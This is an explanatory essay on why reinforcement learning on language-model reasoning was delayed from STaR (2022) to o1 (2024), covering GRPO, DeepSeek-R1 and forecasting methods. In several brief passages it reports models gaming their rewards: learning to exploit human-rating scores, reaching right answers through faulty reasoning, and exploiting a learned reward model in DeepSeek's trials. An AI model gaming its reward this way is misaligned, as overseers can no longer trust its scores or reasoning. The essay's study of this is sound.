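# Why obvious AI ideas go unbuilt for years, and how to forecast which untried techniques will work

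## The question: why do simple AI ideas wait for years?

Some AI techniques can be described in a sentence but take years to get working. The standard example is reinforcement learning on a language model's written reasoning. The model works through a problem in words, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. People were already discussing the idea in 2022, but OpenAI didn't announce o1, the first widely known model trained this way, until September 2024. The rest of the industry soon followed.

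Other methods are now where this one was in 2023. An *unbuilt technique* is a method that people have proposed but nobody has yet shown to work at the scale its supporters have in mind. Its *delay* is the time from the first clear public proposal to the first large-scale success. AI forecasters have to decide what a long delay means, and the case of o1 shows how hard that is even in hindsight.

Around the start of 2025, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on online forums, asked why progress towards o1 had been so slow. As Ruthenis understood it, o1 and its successor o3 were ordinary language models, with no new architecture or elaborate search procedure. OpenAI had trained them to solve mathematics and programming tasks, using a theorem checker or software tests to score their answers. Ruthenis wondered why nobody had trained such a model in 2022 or early 2023, starting from GPT-3 or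 GPT-3.5, and built the result into GPT-4. Companies were already using reinforcement learning to fit models to human ratings, and applying it to reasoning looked like a short step. Ruthenis remembered seeing people raise the idea countless times in those years.

Ruthenis considered the usual explanations for the delay and found them weak. Other laboratories may have lacked money, but Google's DeepMind had plenty. OpenAI may have been too busy enlarging and selling its models, but DeepMind runs many odd experiments in parallel, and many start-ups had good reason to look for an advantage. Long answers cost more to produce, but a company could charge customers by the word. Ruthenis concluded that either industry researchers are surprisingly slow or the obvious version of the idea doesn't work without some strange, unpublished trick, and guessed that the second was true.

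The machine-learning researcher who posts as leogao gave a shorter answer: "simple ideas often require tremendous amounts of effort to make work." Another commenter, who also disclaimed any inside knowledge, described that effort. A researcher implements a promising idea and spends weeks or months getting worse results than the method it was meant to replace. Because the field has little theory, the researcher cannot easily tell a subtle programming error from a bad idea. Even if the idea works at small scale, engineers must then make it fast and stable at large scale, and a company in a hurry to ship a product will prefer a proven method.

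These replies are impressions of how research goes, and neither commenter offered evidence about o1 itself. Ruthenis guessed that the plain idea fails without a hidden trick, while the commenters suggested that it works after a lot of tedious labour. An outsider in 2023 couldn't have told which was right, because either way years would pass before anything appeared.

### How the training works

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *base model* is a language model that has been trained only to make these predictions. It has learned a great deal of mathematics in the process, but nobody has yet trained it to answer questions well.

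A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. At first researchers got it by asking for it in the prompt, without changing the model. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison traced o1 back to the "think step by step" trick, which the paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* introduced in May 2022.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it towards the attempts that scored higher. The score is a *verifiable reward* if a program can compute it, for instance by comparing a numerical answer with the known one or by running code against its tests.

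Suppose a model is asked to calculate 17 × 24 and writes five separate solutions. One splits the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds the parts to get 408, the correct answer. The other four are wrong; one has 17 × 4 = 58 and ends with 398. A program checks only the final number and gives the correct solution 1 point and each of the others 0, so a solution that reached 408 through two errors that cancelled out would also get 1 point. Training then makes the words of the correct solution a little more likely, and the words of the wrong ones a little less likely, when the model is given similar problems.

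How large should each adjustment be? The Chinese company DeepSeek published one answer with its own reasoning model, four months after o1. The method that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used compares each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct solution gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The correct solution therefore affects the model more than any single wrong one. If all five solutions fail or all five succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. For this reason, many developers keep only the problems that their starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, according to *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter by the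 researcher Nathan Lambert in the RLHF Book, a textbook. The method amplifies successes that the model already produces occasionally, so it can't help a model that never finds the right answer.

DeepSeek ran this procedure directly on a base model. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 solutions apiece, so the full run of 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million solutions, each capped at tens of thousands of tokens. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work, although no part of the reward was for rechecking.

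*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported similar figures for o1, which solved 74% of the problems on the same exams, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. DeepSeek's numbers are better evidence about the technique because they come from one model before and after training, while OpenAI compared two different products and gave few details about how it made the newer one.

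DeepSeek's recipe also bears on Ruthenis's guess. It is close to the plain version of the idea, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* calls the result a surprisingly fast replication of o1. A technique that depended on some strange secret should have been harder to copy. But DeepSeek started from a base model from late 2024, so its success does not show whether the plain version would have worked on the 2022 models Ruthenis had asked about.

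### Three meanings of "obvious"

Ruthenis called the idea obvious, and much of the puzzle depends on what that word means. People switch between three meanings without noticing. An obvious idea may be easy to state, so that many people can think of it and explain it to one another. It may be expected to work, meaning that well-informed people would bet on it before seeing the result. Or it may be easy to build with the models, tools and money available at the time.

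Reinforcement learning on reasoning was easy to state. Lambert says its principles were already in the reinforcement learning literature, and research groups had published related methods at small scale from 2022 on.

It is much less clear whether people expected it to work. In August 2024, a month before o1 came out, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in a comment quoted on Willison's weblog that nobody had yet convincingly achieved true reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at production scale. Reinforcement learning from human ratings was a poor substitute, because its score measures what people seem to like, and a model soon learns to game it. A real score was hard to find because it was unclear how a program would grade something like an article summary or a joke.

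Karpathy was describing open-ended tasks, and o1's results did not refute him there. Its large gains came in mathematics, science and programming contests, and OpenAI's own human raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks. But his comment shows that, weeks before the announcement, a leading researcher saw the missing score as the main fact about the field. Someone with that view would have had little reason to bet on a breakthrough that autumn.

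Opinion also varied inside OpenAI. When an interviewer from the investment firm Sequoia Capital asked Ilge Akkaya, one of the researchers on o1, whether she had been convinced from the start that the approach would work, she said no, and recalled that she had once expected robotics to be the way forward. A colleague in the same interview described the point of becoming convinced. This is weak evidence, since Akkaya's answer was as much about the general direction of AI as about one method, but it counts against the view that everyone knew the approach would work and just hadn't got round to it.

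Lambert describes the procedure as a loop that samples several answers to each of several questions, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats over the same data. He calls this "extremely simple", but adds that it needs a careful distribution of data and stable training infrastructure. Those requirements may explain much of the delay, since reinforcement learning had a long record of runs that crashed or failed to learn anything. How easy an idea is to build also changes over time. Lambert lists fourteen reports on reasoning models and their training data between January and June 2025, by which point public recipes and free software were available. Ruthenis judged the idea near the start of that period, when it had just become much easier to build than in 2022.

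Chain-of-thought prompting, by contrast, took almost no work to build. Anyone with access to a capable model could have typed the extra sentence asking it to think step by step. Breunig (2025), in *What exactly are "reasoning" and "thinking" models?*, recounts that its success surprised researchers because nobody had trained the models to reason in steps. In Breunig's own test on *Jeopardy* questions, the trick improved the performance of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, by 14%. OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside users in 2020, but the paper that made the step-by-step phrase famous didn't appear until 2022. So an idea that takes a minute to try can still wait two years if nobody has a reason to expect much from it.

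### Two opposite inferences

When an idea is easy to state but nobody has made it work, a forecaster could naturally draw either of two conclusions. One is that somebody will build it soon, because many people have thought of it, several companies can pay for it, and the rewards are large. The other is that it must not work, because capable people with money have surely tried it and failed without reporting it.

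The optimist and the sceptic both start from the fact that the idea is easy to state. The optimist concludes that it is easy to build, and the sceptic concludes that somebody has already tried it properly, but neither conclusion follows from that fact. For reinforcement learning on reasoning, the optimist would have predicted o1 in 2022 or 2023, a year or two early, and the sceptic would have dismissed the technique at the start of 2024, about nine months before o1 was released.

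An example with invented figures shows how much the sceptic's addition matters. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that a technique can work, and that if it can, serious attempts succeed at a steady rate, after two years on average. After three years of serious attempts, a workable technique would still be unbuilt with probability e^(−1.5), or about 22%, while an unworkable one would certainly be unbuilt. Three years without success therefore lower the chance that the technique works from 50% to about 18%. Now suppose that serious attempts became possible only six months ago, because the necessary models did not exist before. The same three-year delay then includes just six months of serious attempts, and the chance falls to about 44%.

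The assumption of a steady rate is open to dispute. It implies that if the technique can work, the expected wait after three years without success is still two more years. A critic raised this problem in an argument with Ruthenis about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. The critic objected that Ruthenis's reasoning would have put AGI five or more years away right up to the day somebody announced it. Ruthenis, in *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies*, answered that this need not be a mistake. Proofs of mathematical conjectures seem to arrive with a constant chance in any given period, so an unproved conjecture always looks equally far from proof. The critic replied that the remaining obstacles were probably engineering problems, and that neural networks were becoming steadily more useful. Engineering work accumulates, so if that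 is the obstacle, the expected wait should shrink even without visible progress. The argument was about AI as a whole, but the same question applies to any single technique, which may need either a discovery or more engineering work.

The answer can decide a forecast for the next year or two. In his review of 2025, excerpted in Willison (2025), Karpathy described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the new major stage of training. He wrote that it gave so much capability for the money that it absorbed computing power laboratories had meant for larger base models. He attributed most of the year's progress to laboratories working through the "overhang" of this stage, meaning the gains available once the method worked. Models stayed about the same size, while reinforcement learning runs got much longer. This is one well-placed observer's summary, not a measurement. If it is roughly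 right, a forecaster who dismissed the technique in early 2024 would have missed the main source of progress in 2025, and one who expected it in 2022 would have overestimated the models of 2023.

Forecasters faced the same choice again in 2026. On *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a page of brief notes by Ruthenis, people discussed a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They accepted for the sake of argument that AI was already doubling the pace of AI research, and disputed whether that gain would compound. One commenter was mainly unsure whether any "paradigm-shifting algorithmic unlocks" were within quick reach, such as continual learning, in which a deployed model makes lasting improvements from its own experience. Without one, the commenter could not see language models speeding up technological progress by more than a reasonable human-scale amount. Continual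 learning is easy to state, and people have wanted it for years.

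## Dating the delay: reinforcement learning on reasoning, 2021 to 2025

Before explaining a delay, a forecaster has to measure it and find out what people tried in the meantime. Four dates provide most of this information. The *first proposal* is when somebody published the idea clearly enough for a stranger to try it. The *first small-scale result* is when somebody showed a gain, usually on a small model or an easy test. The *first large-scale success* is when the technique clearly beat the alternatives on a leading model. *Wide adoption* is when most major developers were using it.

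The most defensible dates for reinforcement learning on reasoning are March 2022 for both the proposal and the small-scale result, September 2024 for the large-scale success, and the first half of 2025 for wide adoption. By these dates, the delay from proposal to large-scale success was about two and a half years. The starting date is the easiest to dispute because researchers published the idea in pieces.

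### From verifiers to a model that learns from itself

OpenAI had several of the pieces by October 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that most of the later papers also used. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them, but the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), failed on many. The researchers extrapolated from models of different sizes and estimated that, with ordinary training, a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

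"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" proposed adding a verifier, a second model that estimates the probability that a solution is right. The researchers first briefly trained a generator on human-written solutions. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict those marks. On a new problem, the generator wrote another 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be right. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Writing out the steps also helped. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote them out, and 5.2% when the researchers trained it to give only the answer.

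OpenAI already had written reasoning, many attempts per problem and an automatic score, but in this paper it did not use the scores to improve the model that wrote the solutions. The paper also gave an early sign of trouble with learned scores. Accuracy fell when the verifier had more than 400 solutions to choose from, probably because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

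Five months later Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, closed the loop. Their Self-Taught Reasoner starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. It then runs as follows:

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to right answers and discards the rest.
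3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program keeps the successful attempts and deletes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The researchers train the original model on everything the program kept.
5. The newly trained model goes back to step 1, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

The authors pointed out that this is close to reinforcement learning. Suppose the model answers question x with reasoning r and answer ŷ, and scores 1 if ŷ matches the true answer y and 0 if it doesn't. To raise the expected score, the standard method changes the model's parameters in this direction:

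average of [score × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)]

The term ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x) is the direction of change that makes this reasoning and answer more likely. A wrong answer multiplies it by zero, which has the same effect as discarding the answer in step 2.

STaR's training loop worked, but the model was weak. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, solved 3.1% of the GSM8K test problems when shown worked examples, 5.8% after ordinary training on the answers, and 10.7% after STaR. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, STaR raised its score to 72.5%, almost level with a version of GPT-3 about 30 times its size. A reader in the spring of 2022 could have focused on the CommonsenseQA result, which suggested that a small model could catch up with a large one by practising on its own reasoning, or on the GSM8K result, where the model still failed nearly nine out of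 ten grade-school math problems.

STaR, from March 2022, is the best choice for the first proposal because it contains the whole idea, names the connection with reinforcement learning and gives enough detail to copy. There is also a case for 2017, because STaR drew on expert iteration, a technique from that year in which a fast "apprentice" program learns to imitate the choices of a slower "expert", then replaces it. Counting from 2017 would make the delay seven years, but no language model at that time could write out the solution to a word problem.

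### Rewarding answers or rewarding steps

DeepMind tried the obvious idea in 2022, though Ruthenis wondered why a company with so much money had not. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, November 2022) describes a version of the STaR loop run on a model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 training problems, learned from those with right answers, and repeated the process up to five times. That is up to 3.4 million solutions, not far short of the 5.3 million that DeepSeek later used, though the problems were much easier.

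The researchers wanted to know whether to reward a model for its final answer or for each step of its reasoning, so they counted both wrong final answers and right answers reached through at least one faulty step.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt only | 41.5% | not measured |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
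| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a learned score | 12.7% | 3.4% |

In the first four rows, the system gave the most common of 96 answers. In the last row, a reward model supplied the training score and weighted the votes. Like Cobbe's verifier, it was trained to predict whether an answer was right.

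Reinforcement learning on final answers removed almost half of the prompted model's errors, but training the model to imitate a few thousand human solutions did slightly better. When a model already had that training, reinforcement learning lowered its error rate by only about two percentage points, though the drop was larger, from 41.1% to 35.0%, when the model had a single attempt at each problem. Someone deciding what to fund next could reasonably have concluded that the technique reduced the need for human labelling but would not greatly improve performance.

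Rewarding final answers also seemed to teach models bad reasoning. On a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer of 12. This gave anyone who wanted to trust the reasoning a reason to reward the steps instead.

The same paper shows that a trend line can be badly misleading when the method changes. Its best system solved 87.3% of the problems with a model less than half the size of GPT-3. Thirteen months earlier, Cobbe and colleagues had calculated that ordinary training would need an enormously larger model to solve 80%.

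OpenAI pursued the step-by-step approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues moved to the base model of GPT-4 and to MATH, a much harder set of problems. Human labellers marked about 800,000 individual steps as correct, incorrect or unclear, and a reward model learned to predict their marks. The researchers scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were right, so one doubtful step could lower the score sharply. A solution with three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 would score about 0.4.

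When this reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and maths exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The exam comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the two reward models had different training data, but marking the steps also worked better in a controlled test on smaller models.

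"Let's Verify Step by Step" called reinforcement learning on the generator "a natural next step" but deliberately left it out. That omission matters more to the history of the delay than the paper's results. By May 2023, OpenAI had a strong base model, hard problems with checkable answers, and a team that had named the next step in print. It announced o1 sixteen months later.

### The idea in early 2024

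In January 2024, ByteDance published the most direct of these early tests, *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It first trained a model briefly on worked solutions, then applied PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A right answer earned 1 point. On problems with numerical answers, a wrong number earned 0.1, to encourage the model to at least finish, and an unreadable answer earned nothing. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from where it started.

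On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLLAMA scored 43.6% after ordinary training and 53.3% after ReFT. When it wrote its reasoning as Python programs, the scores were 63.7% and 75.3%. A close relative of STaR that learned only from right answers reached 44.7% with reasoning in words, which suggests most of the gain came from learning from mistakes or from the penalty on drifting. With Galactica as the starting model, the two methods scored within half a point of each other, so the advantage wasn't reliable.

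These were respectable gains from a small experiment. ReFT used eight graphics processors and went through about 7,500 GSM8K training problems 300 times, or some 2.2 million attempts. That was plenty of practice, but the questions were easy and the solutions were short, with a limit of 1,024 tokens each.

In early 2024 DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that later trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict from an unfinished solution how well it will turn out. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is hard to learn when the only score comes at the end. GRPO drops the second model and compares finished solutions with one another. The algorithm was therefore public about a year before its first large-scale success.

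### What OpenAI was doing in private

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that its internal name was Strawberry. The best account of what came before is Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, in which Akkaya admitted to having had doubts.

Brown recalled years of research, much of which "didn't actually pan out". He said OpenAI's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work and kept funding it despite the setbacks. Lightman, who led the 2023 paper on marking steps, had been at the company for about two and a half years, which puts his arrival around the spring of 2022, when STaR came out. He had spent most of that time trying to make models better at maths, and he and his colleagues had built several special-purpose systems for it. OpenAI has kept a team on maths.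 A researcher who worked on its entry for the International Mathematical Olympiad told Scientific American that the team was called MathGen.

Lightman became convinced when a model trained with the o1 method, after various fixes and changes, beat all the special-purpose systems on maths tests. In its reasoning, he saw it detect that it was stuck, back up and look for another approach. He had long waited to see this and had doubted that a model generating one token at a time would ever do it.

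Brown remembered much discussion of how to build in that kind of backtracking. People tried various things before the team decided to at least test, as a baseline, letting the model think for longer. Backtracking and self-correction then appeared without anyone designing them. According to Lightman, Brown asked several times why they didn't let the model think longer. Each time they did, the model improved, and Brown would look at them as though they had never tried it. The story is partly a joke at the team's own expense, but it suggests that even full-time specialists with good equipment can leave a simple step untried for a while.

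The researchers gave this account after the project had succeeded, and people tend to describe successful projects as more purposeful than they felt at the time. The interview also gives no date for the model that convinced Lightman. It must have existed before September 2024, perhaps many months before, so the first large-scale success came earlier than the public one. Still, the researchers' account makes it very unlikely that OpenAI had overlooked the idea. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, likewise said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company had worked on reasoning for years.

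### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported training it with GRPO, a method that gives each solution in a group an advantage, which is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a hard problem and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are right on an easier problem, each right solution gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A solution with the rarer outcome for its problem therefore has a larger effect on training, whether it is right or wrong. STaR would have kept the right solutions in both cases and learned nothing from the wrong ones.

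The next step limits how far one batch of solutions can move the model. GRPO computes a ratio, ρ, between the probability of a solution under the updated model and its probability under the model that wrote it. Training then tries to increase the following quantity:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. ReFT set ε at 0.2, so training gives no extra credit for making a good solution more than 20% more likely. DeepSeek set ε at 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, so a good solution could become eleven times as likely before reaching the limit. DeepSeek had found that a low limit blocked much of the learning and a high one could make training unstable. The drift term penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.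 The idea fits in one sentence, but it depends on a value of ε that nobody could have worked out from that sentence.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose to 77.9%. That figure comes from DeepSeek's revised paper. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written a month after the release, gave a final score of 71.0%. Accuracy and solution length both jumped at about step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

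DeepSeek had GPT-4o, an older model, answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. With one attempt per problem, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%, so their training had added something that repeated guessing could not.

R1-Zero was a poor product, however, because its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same solution. DeepSeek collected thousands of readable examples, trained a model on them, and applied reinforcement learning again. It then repeated both steps, adding general writing tasks and scores based on human preferences. The first attempt at a more readable model cut the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%, but the later stages recovered the loss. A technique can work in the laboratory some time before a company can sell a product based on it, so forecasts of product releases should allow time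 for this kind of work.

DeepSeek also described two approaches that it tried early on and abandoned. One was to reward individual steps during training. Lightman and colleagues had scored steps to choose between solutions, in the most impressive public result of 2023. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define and harder to check. Models labelled them unreliably, and people couldn't label enough of them. When a learned reward model set the score, the model in training found ways to exploit it, and retraining the reward model complicated the process. DeepSeek still found step scores useful for picking the best of several finished solutions, so its failure to train with them doesn't contradict the 2023 result.

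The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go. It explores many possible continuations and uses a value model to estimate which are promising. DeepSeek divided answers into parts, searched over them, and trained on the best answers it found. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. Capping the number of branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and DeepSeek couldn't train a value model good enough to keep improving the results.

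Outsiders could not see this work at the time, so an observer in mid-2024 would have assumed from DeepSeek's silence that it was inactive. Even *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the path from GRPO to R1, could date the two failures only to "the early stages" of the project.

DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove either approach hopeless. Within months, *DeepSearch* (2025) returned to tree search, building it into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model averaged 62.95% on six maths tests, compared with 49.46% for the small R1-based model that this line of training started from. The gain combines the effects of search and ordinary reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence for tree search itself.

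R1 may not be a fully independent success, because its base model had learned from web pages, and DeepSeek noticed that some of them contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not added such text on purpose. As a check, it applied the technique to a different base model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which had come out in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 training updates, this model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So the technique could help a model that had never seen o1's output, although the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's, and DeepSeek's first attempts with other small models had brought no meaningful gain.

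Thirty months passed between STaR and o1, but most competitors released their own versions within nine months of o1. McGrew said that reasoning had spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "in a few months". In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher called R1 "quite influential" and linked it to almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models. A forecaster who waits for public proof that a technique works will have little time before it is widely used.

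### How much of the delay was inaction?

Researchers were trying to apply reinforcement learning to reasoning for almost all of the delay. No gap between these papers lasted much longer than eight months, and Lightman was working on maths at OpenAI for most of the period. But the published experiments differed somewhat from what later worked. DeepMind and ByteDance gave their models millions of attempts at grade-school problems. R1-Zero had a much stronger base model, harder problems, and a limit on solution length at least 32 times ReFT's. No published experiment before o1 combined all three with a reward for the final answer.

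In the first fourteen of the thirty months between STaR and o1, until May 2023, researchers published real but mostly modest gains. For the remaining sixteen, OpenAI had a suitable model and suitable problems. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time OpenAI spent on failed approaches, on engineering, or without having tried the right combination, though the interviews suggest some of each. OpenAI's inaction after GPT-4 therefore lasted at most sixteen months, and probably far less.

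The length of the delay depends a good deal on the starting date, and so does what a forecaster would have concluded from it. The last column of the table gives the chance, as judged just before o1 came out, that the technique could work. It uses the same invented assumptions as the earlier example, which are even odds at the start and an average wait of two years if the technique can work.

| Start of the count | What had happened | Months until o1 | Chance that it could work |
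|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | OpenAI trains verifiers on GSM8K | 35 | 19% |
| March 2022 | STaR trains a model on its own reasoning | 30 | 22% |
| November 2022 | DeepMind tests the loop on a 70-billion-parameter model | 22 | 29% |
| May 2023 | OpenAI names the next step, with GPT-4 available | 16 | 34% |
| January 2024 | ReFT applies PPO to final answers | 8 | 42% |

The right start for measuring the delay is March 2022, when the idea became public. May 2023 is a better start for judging whether the technique could work, because a serious attempt needed a model of roughly GPT-4's strength. Using the earlier date for both purposes would have counted fourteen months when models were too weak as evidence against the idea.

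Every figure in the last column is below 50%, even though the technique was about to succeed. The calculation includes the number of months without a breakthrough but leaves out the progress made during them. STaR had nearly doubled GPT-J's score on maths problems, DeepMind had removed almost half of a prompted model's errors, and ReFT had added about ten points. A forecaster who counted those papers only as failures to produce o1 would have discarded the best evidence available.

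## Finding out why an idea has not been built

Time without reported results counts against a technique only if somebody could have made a serious attempt during it, so a forecaster has to find out why the technique has not been built. A simple idea can go unbuilt for at least seven reasons: a missing prerequisite, missing small fixes, cost, unsuitable hardware, poor incentives, secrecy, and the idea not working. Controlled experiments have shown the effect of a missing prerequisite, but the evidence for most of the other reasons is historical or comes from people's recollections.

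### A missing prerequisite

Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, thinks reasoning training needed capable base models first. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview, he said it would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. People had also tried chain-of-thought prompts on very small models and seen little benefit. But Brown conceded that reasoning models "could have happened earlier", and he did not think better base models were the whole explanation. In their notes, the interviewers suggest that o1 needed GPT-4 and GPT-4o first, but they call this hypothesis "unablated", meaning that nobody has tested it by repeating the work without those models.

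By this account, GPT-2 was too weak and GPT-4 was strong enough. But Ruthenis had asked about the models in between, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and Brown's argument doesn't show whether they were strong enough.

A weak base model is a problem because reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the group size DeepSeek used, is 1 − (1 − p)^16. That is 81% when p is 10%, 15% when p is 1%, and 0.16% when p is 0.01%. At 0.01%, the model would learn from only about one problem in 600.

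But success rates aren't the only thing that matters. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical training to two small models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

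The researchers suspected that Qwen had useful habits that Llama lacked, so they looked for four: checking results, backing up after a mistake, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers briefly trained Llama on sample solutions showing the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. It did just as well when every sample solution was wrong, so it was learning the habits and not the answers. Samples that contained only placeholder tokens left it at 30% to 35%.

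A second experiment changed Llama's training data. The researchers sorted mathematical web pages by how much checking and backtracking they contained, had a larger model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained separate copies of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. The copy trained on pages rich in checking and backtracking then improved as much as Qwen, while the other copy improved little. Checking and backtracking appeared infrequently in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections.

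This supports Brown's general point but casts some doubt on the idea that the prerequisite was size. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of the habits overall but still rarely backtracked. And 8.3 million tokens is very little text, so somebody who knew what was missing might have supplied it years earlier. The experiment can't show that this would have worked on GPT-3, because it used small models from 2024 and a single game. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) extends the comparison to more subjects. With little data or unreliable rewards, Qwen learned general methods in maths and science but not in problems about graphs (networks of points and links), where its earlier training had prepared it less well, and Llama didn't learn them in any of the three. A model may therefore be ready for a technique in one field but not in another.

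*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) uses a task simple enough to analyse to study why a base model might need reinforcement learning to use the right habits it already has. The model is given 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and must predict whether their product is +1 or −1. Some training examples give only the answer, while others give the running product after each number, a kind of chain of thought. The model easily learns to continue a running product but cannot learn to give the answer directly, so when it skips the running product, it is right only half the time.

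Suppose a quarter of the examples are long. Ordinary training teaches the model to write long answers a quarter of the time, so a randomly sampled answer is right 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). But if the model always picks its most likely next token, it writes short answers and does no better than chance, even after nearly 13 million training examples.

The tipping point is when one third of the answers are long. Let p be the share of long answers. A long answer begins with the first input number, and so do half of the short ones, by chance. After writing that number, the model is more likely to continue than to stop if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

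Reinforcement learning can push the model past this point quickly. In an idealised version, training keeps all the long answers and the half of the short ones that are right. If 25% of answers are long at the start, they make up 40% of those kept (0.25 ÷ 0.625). If the model learns to reproduce that mix, the share rises to 57% in the next round and 73% in the one after. The ratio of long to short answers doubles each round, so even a starting share of 1% passes one third after six rounds. In the researchers' experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% within a few rounds. But when they began reinforcement learning before ordinary training had taught the model to write long answers correctly, the answers could get longer without the model ever mastering the task.

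A model can score no better than chance in normal use and still have most of what a technique needs. A forecaster can check for this by sampling many answers to each problem and seeing whether any are right. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

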